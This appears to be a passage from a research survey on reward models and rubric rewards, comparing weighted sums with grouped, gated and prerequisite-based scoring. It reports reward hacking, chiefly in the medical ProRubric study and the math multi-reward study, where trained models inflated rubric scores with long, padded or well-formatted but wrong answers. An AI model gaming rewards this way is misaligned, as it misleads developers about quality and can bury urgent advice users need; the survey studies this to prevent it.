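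Li, Sclar and colleagues trained on comments from 2022 and also tested on comments from January 2023. Accuracy fell to 69.3%, compared with 68.0% for each of the other two models. Both tests use new examples but withhold no combination of attributes, and the change of date alone lowered accuracy by more than 15 points. The researchers also checked the weights against the votes and found that the correlation between verbosity and preference was 0.12 in a history community and −0.06 in one for animated images. These weak correlations have opposite signs, which ArmoRM's non-negative weights could not reproduce.

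### Learning the parts and the whole together

Another approach trains a model on attribute ratings but doesn't need them in the final score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to produce both an overall score, learned from comparisons, and several attribute ratings. Both use the same internal representation, so learning to rate the attributes also affects the overall score.

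The researchers used these scores to choose the best of up to 405 responses and had a larger reward model evaluate the choices. Using the overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute ratings, which suggests that the ratings helped mainly by improving the shared representation. Combining scores from separately trained overall and attribute models selected worse responses than an ordinary overall model did, because the attribute model had less data and weakened the combined score.

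They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a response with overall score s has an average attribute rating of at least cs − ε, for constants c and ε. One assumption is that attribute ratings and overall scores tend to rise together. This minimum doesn't guarantee that the response with the higher overall score has the higher average rating. If c = 1 and ε = 2, responses with overall scores of 3 and 2 have average ratings of at least 1 and 0, but the second response's average could still be higher.

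Zhang, Liu and colleagues call their test out-of-distribution because the prompts came from a different dataset than the training data. They didn't control which attributes occurred together, so the test can't show whether the shared network learned shortcuts like those that Li and Xiao found.

### Do better rubric weights help?

In October 2026, two papers reached apparently different conclusions about how to weight the criteria in a rubric. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the AI judge's verdicts on them fixed, and changed only the way of combining the verdicts. The table shows how often each total picked the preferred response:

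| Way of combining | DeepSeek as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Weights assigned through a hierarchy | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Weighted sum with reweighting | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Hierarchy with reweighting | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The reweighting method, which comes from earlier work, gives less weight to criteria that overlap. Neither it nor the hierarchy produced a consistent gain.

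Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, also held the criteria and verdicts fixed, but better weights improved accuracy on all six benchmarks they tried. They ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and convert the answers into weights. One of their cases asks for the capital of France. If every criterion counts equally, an answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing beats one that just says Paris, because it meets two criteria and the correct answer meets one. Suppose the language model judges correctness more important than either of the other criteria, and those two equally important. If "more important" means three times the weight, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

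The two papers started from different baselines. Yang, Pan and colleagues compared their method with equal weights, whereas Qian and colleagues' simplest rule already used importance ratings from 1 to 5. On RubricBench, a benchmark that appears in both papers, Yang, Pan and colleagues report:

| Weights | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1% |
| Assigned directly by a language model | 77.8% |
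| Reduced for overlapping criteria | 78.0% |
| From pairwise comparisons of importance | 79.5% |

The second and third rows are almost tied, which fits Qian and colleagues' result. Pairwise comparisons add another 1.7 points to direct weighting. Tuning may explain part of this gain, because the researchers chose two settings separately for each benchmark. Their method still beat the strongest alternative on average across four benchmarks whenever "more important" meant at least twice the weight.

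Both papers address how to weight the criteria, but not whether to add the scores. Passing weights through a hierarchy changes how much each criterion counts, but the total is still a weighted sum. Neither paper tests a different kind of rule, such as one that gives no credit for friendliness when the answer is wrong. The test pairs were also new examples, but their combinations of attributes are unknown.

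Mistakes in judging the criteria may be a larger problem than the weights. Qian and colleagues took responses that met every criterion, edited them to violate particular ones, and asked the AI judges which criteria each response met. When an edit violated one criterion, the DeepSeek judge assessed every criterion correctly 27% of the time and the Llama judge 34%. When an edit violated several related criteria, these figures fell to 12% and 14%. This standard is strict, since one wrong verdict counts as a failure. Showing the judge where each criterion belonged in the rubric's hierarchy improved the results in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

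The edited responses come closer to testing new combinations than ordinary benchmark pairs do, because the researchers chose which criteria would fail together. But the researchers tested only whether the judge reads the criteria correctly and did not ask how much people would like the edited responses.

### Equal weights can have unequal effects

Two criteria with the same weight can affect a ranking by different amounts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, equal to the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" when asked whether the response meets it. They define a criterion's *gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. If three equally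 weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10, a response that meets only the first will typically outrank one that meets only the other two.

This resembles the problem of adding a typo scorer to a correctness scorer. The obvious solution, putting all criteria on the same scale, made the ranking worse in five of the six cases Fan and colleagues tested. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that responses that meet it average 1 and the rest average 0. With one of the three ways they scored the criteria, the share of groups of responses that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

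Noise is part of the explanation. Suppose a criterion's scores typically vary by 5 points around their averages. If its gain is 20, rescaling reduces this noise to 0.25, a quarter of the effect of meeting the criterion. If its gain is 5, the noise becomes 1, as large as the effect. Rescaling therefore increases the influence of criteria that the judge can barely assess.

The best weight for a score depends on both how much people value the attribute and how reliably the scorer measures it. Weights fitted to people's choices combine these two factors. If a correctness scorer is reliable on hedged answers but not on confident ones, a weight fitted mostly to hedged answers will be too high for confident mistakes, even when the judges' values are additive.

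### Tests in which the right answer is already a sum

Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by how many criteria each response truly meets. This makes adding the right rule by definition, so any misranking comes from errors in the scores. That is a sensible way to study scoring errors, but it can't show whether people would add up the criteria in the same way.

The same problem can occur in data for training reward models. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe how developers convert UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, into comparisons. Some use its overall rating, while others average the ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness and label the response with the higher average as preferred. When the labels come from these averages, a weighted sum of accurate attribute scores can predict every comparison, including those with untested combinations,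 because the labels were calculated from attribute ratings rather than taken from a judgment of the whole response.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each of several teachers in simulated control tasks, then optimize weighted sums of the learned rewards. The teachers are formulas that add up quantities such as speed and energy use, so success shows that the method can learn additive preferences when they exist. A human teacher who cares about energy use only at high speed would be a harder test, because that preference is not additive.

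### Preferences combined only after training

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing combinations that training left out, although it combines language models rather than reward models. It defines three pairs of opposite preferences: simple or expert-level, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one from each pair gives eight combinations. GPT-4 compared responses according to one preference at a time, and the researchers trained a separate language model on the comparisons for each of the six preferences. For a user who wants simple, thorough and friendly answers, they average the parameters of the three corresponding models.

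The merged models' main competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations. Its reward was the average of three scores, one for each preference. Both answered 50 new prompts under every combination. Excluding ties, the merged models won 53.0% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 but 43.8% of those judged by crowdworkers.

With at most 400 comparisons, the standard error is at least 2.5 points, so GPT-4's judgments are compatible with a tie. The crowdworkers' preference for joint training is clearer, though still not measured very precisely. They also preferred the merged models to an ordinary model given all three preferences in its instructions, by 62.5% to 37.5%. By human judgment, preferences learned separately carried over usefully to new combinations, but training on the combinations worked better.

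The researchers later added sassy and sarcastic styles, raising the number of combinations to 16. They trained two more separate models and retrained the competitor on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 now preferred the merged models 59.1% of the time. Human raters need to check this result, since GPT-4 and the crowdworkers had disagreed about the original eight combinations.

Even this experiment does not test whether people's preferences are additive. The judges compared the two answers on each of the three preferences separately. An answer gained a point for each preference it won and lost a point for each it lost, and the total decided the winner. This scoring does not account for cases where a concise, expert-level answer is useless because it leaves out steps that even an expert needs.

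The competitor worked better with one reward model that received each preference as an instruction than with several separate reward models. Jang and colleagues suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on the same scale.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses ArmoRM to test a different kind of novelty. The researchers trained language models on mixtures of two of ArmoRM's 19 attributes and evaluated them on five attributes, including three left out of training. The results show how training on some attributes affects others, but each evaluation covers only one attribute.

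Few studies appear to have deliberately tested reward models on combinations of attributes withheld from training. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 1,097 cases in which the right choice depends on what the user asked for, describes generalization across diverse preferences as largely unexplored.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures how well training data cover a test set by calculating how strongly the training comparisons connect to the test comparisons, much like the graph that links levels through tested profiles. The researchers trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested every version on UltraFeedback. Connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that the size of the reward differences did not. Four training sets are too few to show how strong the relationship is, and the measure,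 like average accuracy, can miss a gap at a single combination.

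## What happens when a model is trained to maximize the combined score

Tests on held-out comparisons use a fixed set of responses, but training a language model against the same score changes the responses it writes. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score overvalues some combination of attributes, the language model writes responses with that combination more and more often, even if they were rare at first.

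Suppose that judges value all of a model's answers equally, but the reward model scores one combination 4 points too high. (The additive rule made an error of this size on the confident wrong answer.) Suppose also that this combination appears in one answer out of 1,000, too rarely to affect average accuracy much. To keep the trained model close to the original, developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The model that maximizes this penalized reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, the overvalued combination grows from 0.1% to 5% of the answers. With β = 0.5 it grows to 75%, and without a penalty it can grow to 100%.

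### Easy criteria can outweigh a critical one

A rubric reward usually has the form

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m) / (sum of the positive weights),

where s_i is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i applies to the response and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. In this invented rubric for a user with chest pain, the first criterion matters far more than the others:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
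|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | yes | no |
| Says that chest pain can be serious | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | yes | yes |
| Mentions muscle strain | 3 | no | yes |
| Mentions stress | 3 | no | yes |
| Suggests keeping a symptom diary | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends a check-up | 3 | no | yes |
| Total | 28 | 16 | 18 |

The long answer earns 18/28 = 0.64 and the short one 16/28 = 0.57, although only the short one tells the user what to do. The long answer's points on other criteria compensate for this omission. If the first criterion were worth more than 18 points, every answer that met it would beat every answer that didn't.

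Even then, training might neglect it. The expected reward is the same weighted sum with each s replaced by p, the probability that the model meets the criterion, so the result depends heavily on how easily training can raise each p. Suppose the model mentions the ambulance 10% of the time and meets each easy criterion half the time. Raising the 10% to 20% adds 0.036 to the expected reward. Raising all six easy criteria to 90% adds 0.26, and the model may be able to do that just by writing longer answers.

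Most of the studies below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the answers mentions an ambulance, their scores differ only because of the easy criteria, no matter how much weight the ambulance criterion has.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

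*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how such a reward affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria. An AI judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results.

They evaluated the results on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, using two scores from another AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation, like the checklists used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

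Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model's 10,890-character answer failed both physician criteria. One of these is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

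Comparisons by two AI judges that saw no rubric added to the evidence of harm from the physician criteria. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 94% of the time.

### Combining the same criteria differently

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

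R = Σ_k W_k × (product of q_i over the criteria i in group k) / Σ_k W_k

Here q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i (or avoids the fault it describes) and 0 otherwise, and W_k is the total weight of group k, ignoring minus signs. In the chest pain example, let the first three criteria form one group, the next two a second and the last two a third. The short answer still scores 16/28 = 0.57, but the long one now scores only 12/28 = 0.43.

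This *conjunctive* rule also changes which improvements training rewards most. If the model meets each criterion independently with probability p_i, the expected reward rises with p_i at the rate

(W_k / ΣW) × (product of p_j for the other criteria in the same group).

Suppose the model mentions the ambulance 10% of the time and meets each of the other two criteria in that group 90% of the time. Mentioning the ambulance ten percentage points more often adds 0.046 to the expected reward, nine times as much as the same increase for either of the other criteria. Under the weighted sum, it would add only 3.3 times as much as the same increase for either of the others.

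ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels all of the group's points. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected examinations and clear communication.

To separate the effect of grouping from that of rewriting, the researchers also trained models on the original wording. In one version, the judge checked whether all the criteria in a group were met. In another, it read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

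| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria scored separately and summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
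| Summed, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Training on the sum of the criterion scores lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third, and scoring them as one list recovered 10.7, nearly 40%. Coverage also rose. But without a KL penalty, all these variants stayed at least 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to ProRubric still adding up the group scores, which lets extra material in one group make up for a failure in another.

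It helped to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. The results also don't show that a strict "all or nothing" rule is best. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and a judge that gives one overall score can weigh the criteria in any way.

Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, while grouping made them only 11% shorter and raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may account for some of the remaining loss.

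A KL penalty helped training on the summed reward only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Appropriateness was still 27.9 with β = 0.01 and recovered to 49.3 with β = 0.04, but at that strength coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. ProRubric with β = 0.01 looks like a better compromise, since it kept nearly half of ProRubric's coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness.

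Other judges found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. GPT-5.6-luna's appropriateness scores fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and grouping raised them to 22.4. Scores from a judge in the same model family as the one that supplied the training reward fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who evaluates a model with a judge closely related to the training judge may therefore underestimate the damage.

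The researchers also trained the model simply to imitate answers from a published collection, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, although accuracy on two sets of exam questions fell by 5 to 6 points. Picking the best of six by rubric score thus did no such harm, whereas hundreds of steps of training on the summed score did. (The quality of the candidates may also have helped.)

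### Finding the overvalued combinations before training

A developer can look for these problems without training anything. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Summed | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
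| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that drops the key advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points, if the two effects add. Grouping removes the gain from naming items. It barely changes the penalty for a needless test, which few criteria mention, but ProRubric's failure clauses make that penalty large. Deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under all three rewards, which may be another reason none of them restored appropriateness.

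### Where summing did less harm

The same study trained separate models for science questions, dialogue and writing. To compare them, the researchers used 200 prompts per domain and four general criteria, including whether the answer addresses the main request first and leaves out needless material. The table shows the change from the untrained model:

| Domain | Summed | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
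| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical rubrics contain many criteria that a bare mention can satisfy. In science, where a criterion may require a derivation, naming an item without explaining it didn't raise the reward. But adding correct but unrequested material raised the summed reward in every domain, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. The science model therefore lost focus by adding substantive content.

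Whether that counts as harm depends on the judge. When the two judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 99% of clear cases and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue, and almost always did in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved under a reward that also favored extra material. The domains differed in their rubrics as well as their tasks, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and about 30 in the others.

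### More criteria met, at twice the length

In November 2026, developers at the Korean company NAVER described a similar comparison from the training of a medical model, KMed-31B. One version trained on separately scored criteria and their weighted sum, the other on a single rating of the whole list. They tested both on two HealthBench collections, one of especially hard conversations and one of conversations that physicians wrote:

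| | Separate, summed | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, raw score | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Hard, length-adjusted | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| Professional, raw score | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| Professional, length-adjusted | 44.6 | 53.5 |

The adjustment subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 on the hard set, and 2.94 on the other set. Judging by the gaps between raw and adjusted scores, answers on the hard set must have averaged about 8,700 characters for one version and 4,400 for the version trained on overall ratings. The two would tie on that set if the penalty were 1.3 points per 1,000 characters. Readers who would penalize length more than that should prefer the model trained on overall ratings, as its developers did.

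They suggest that an overall rating stops rising once further details no longer change the judge's impression, while the sum keeps rising with each additional criterion met. By the end, the version trained on the sum met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, and the version trained on the overall rating met 72.9%.

The raw scores show the opposite of the ProRubric study, in which one overall score gave higher coverage than the sum. The two studies used different models and judges, and most KMed-31B configurations were trained only once. The length-adjusted results agree with the ProRubric study, but length is only a rough substitute for appropriateness.

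### Gates and prerequisites

A *gated* reward applies a threshold rule to a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mark each criterion as essential or additional and give it a score from 0 to 1. They compute the usual weighted sum, but replace it with zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met. If the ambulance criterion were the essential one in the chest pain example, the long answer would score 0 and the short one would still score 0.57.

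They trained a model that answers questions about images and compared their reward with one that checks only the final answer. With their reward, the average over 15 benchmarks was 77.7 compared with 76.4 on one training set, 78.1 compared with 76.4 on another, and 78.2 compared with 77.4 on a third. The new reward also added criteria and changed how they were scored, so the gate may account for little of the improvement. The benchmarks mostly have correct answers, so they test accuracy, not how people judge combinations.

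Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, let one criterion depend on another. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should shrink if the facts are wrong. For each rubric, a language model draws a graph of such prerequisites before training starts. If criterion i has one prerequisite j, its adjusted score is

q_i = p_i × [q_j + (1 − q_j)λ],

where p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, q_j is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of the credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 where the criterion applies only if the other holds. If an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.1 for accuracy, a strong prerequisite cuts the 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. With several prerequisites, the adjustments multiply. The reward is then the weighted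 sum of the adjusted scores.

They compared this rule with a plain sum and with *hard gating*, which uses the same graph but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gating | Partial reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

A graph with randomly placed links did slightly worse than the plain sum on the medical benchmark, so the improvement depends on which criteria the graph connects. HealthBench itself scores answers by a weighted sum, and training on the adjusted reward gave a higher sum than training on the sum did, so the improvement isn't just an effect of using a different metric.

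### Would better weights or better criteria be enough?

In one case, better weights were enough to fix the problem. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on math problems with rewards for three desirable qualities: a correct answer, the right format and controlled length. With equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2, while a correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted scores 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 as the average accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. After training, the model solved 37.5% of test problems, down from 55.9% before.

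Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward raised the share of problems solved to 45.9%. But at that ratio, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted scores the same as a correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted, so a larger weight might have worked better. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to attributes whose scores lag, fluctuate or stop improving. Their model solved 60.7%, even though its reward is still a weighted sum at every step.

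The damage from equal weights also depended on the setup. With PPO, an older training algorithm, the equally weighted model solved 54.3% of the problems. With GRPO and equal weights, another base model improved from 8.5% to 15.9%. Equal weights did almost as well as adaptive ones when the attributes were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together: Qwen3-4B averaged 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones. Additive models of human choices have trouble in the opposite case, when attributes are negatively correlated. ArmoRM provided both the rewards and the final scores in the Qwen3-4B experiment, so people might not agree with the result.

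Better weights did not help in the ProRubric study. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness stayed about the same, at 25.3. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if all the criteria had started with similar weights, the ordinary ones would still have outweighed the critical ones by about three to two.

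The criteria may also be at fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same reversal in medicine and science, where judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. It attributes this partly to weak judges, who gave credit for criteria that stronger judges rejected, and partly to rubrics that omit important faults. This explanation is incomplete, because in the ProRubric results appropriateness rose when only the combination rule changed. But regrouping recovered only about a third of the loss, and faults missing from the rubric could account for much of the rest.

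When the ProRubric researchers added one criterion, telling the judge to check whether each answer responds to the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking, appropriateness under the summed reward rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping had raised it by slightly more. With the new criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the single overall score reached 44.1. These gains may overstate the criterion's benefit, because it covers almost the same things as the physician criteria used for testing. Still, improving both the list of criteria and the rule for combining them worked better than improving either alone.

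Lv and colleagues also tried writing the prerequisites into the criteria and adding up the scores as usual. Averaged over both models, this raised the benchmark score from 66.5 to 70.2. Their rule raised it to 73.3, so rewriting the criteria achieved a little over half of the rule's gain.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the criteria and the weighted sum but randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to exploit the rubric with a fixed template. However, each criterion contributes a fixed amount when averaged over the random choices, so points from easy criteria can still make up for missing a critical one.

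### Strict rules can leave nothing to learn from

GRPO learns only from differences among answers to the same prompt, and a rule that requires every criterion to be met can erase those differences. If a model meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all the criteria in a group of five 33% of the time, and eight answers to the same prompt get identical verdicts on that group only about 4% of the time. With a single group of 30 criteria, the model meets all of them 0.1% of the time, and all eight answers get the same verdict 99% of the time.

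ProRubric tested merging every rubric into one group. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for the ProRubric method, though appropriateness was no lower. Fan and colleagues note that simply counting yes-or-no verdicts, without a conjunctive rule, also produces many ties.

Hard gating has a related weakness. One mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. Lv and colleagues had people label 300 cases. Where the prerequisite really held, hard gating kept 23% of the credit the answers deserved, while partial reduction kept 65%. That probably explains why hard gating did worse than the plain sum.

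Groups can also be harder to judge than single criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds that weak judges repeatedly give too much credit to answers that meet only part of a compound criterion, and every conjunctive group is a compound criterion. When the ProRubric researchers edited answers to satisfy a criterion only in part, ProRubric's reward rose by 3.3 points, while the summed reward rose by 2.2.

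### What the AI judges may be missing

No physicians scored the trained models' answers in the ProRubric study, but the researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against existing physician labels for the same criteria. Its agreement with those labels was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 compared with the average physician's 0.57.

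The same judge scored every model, so its errors may partly cancel in comparisons between rewards, unless it favors a style that one reward encourages. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in 67% of clear cases, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. Both the harm from summing and the benefit of grouping appear under every judge that scored the physician criteria, but it remains unclear whether even the improved training made the medical answers better overall.

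Lv and colleagues had people compare 250 pairs of answers in a blind test. The raters preferred the model trained with partial reduction to the one trained on the plain sum in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% interval, 67% to 78%). They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right.
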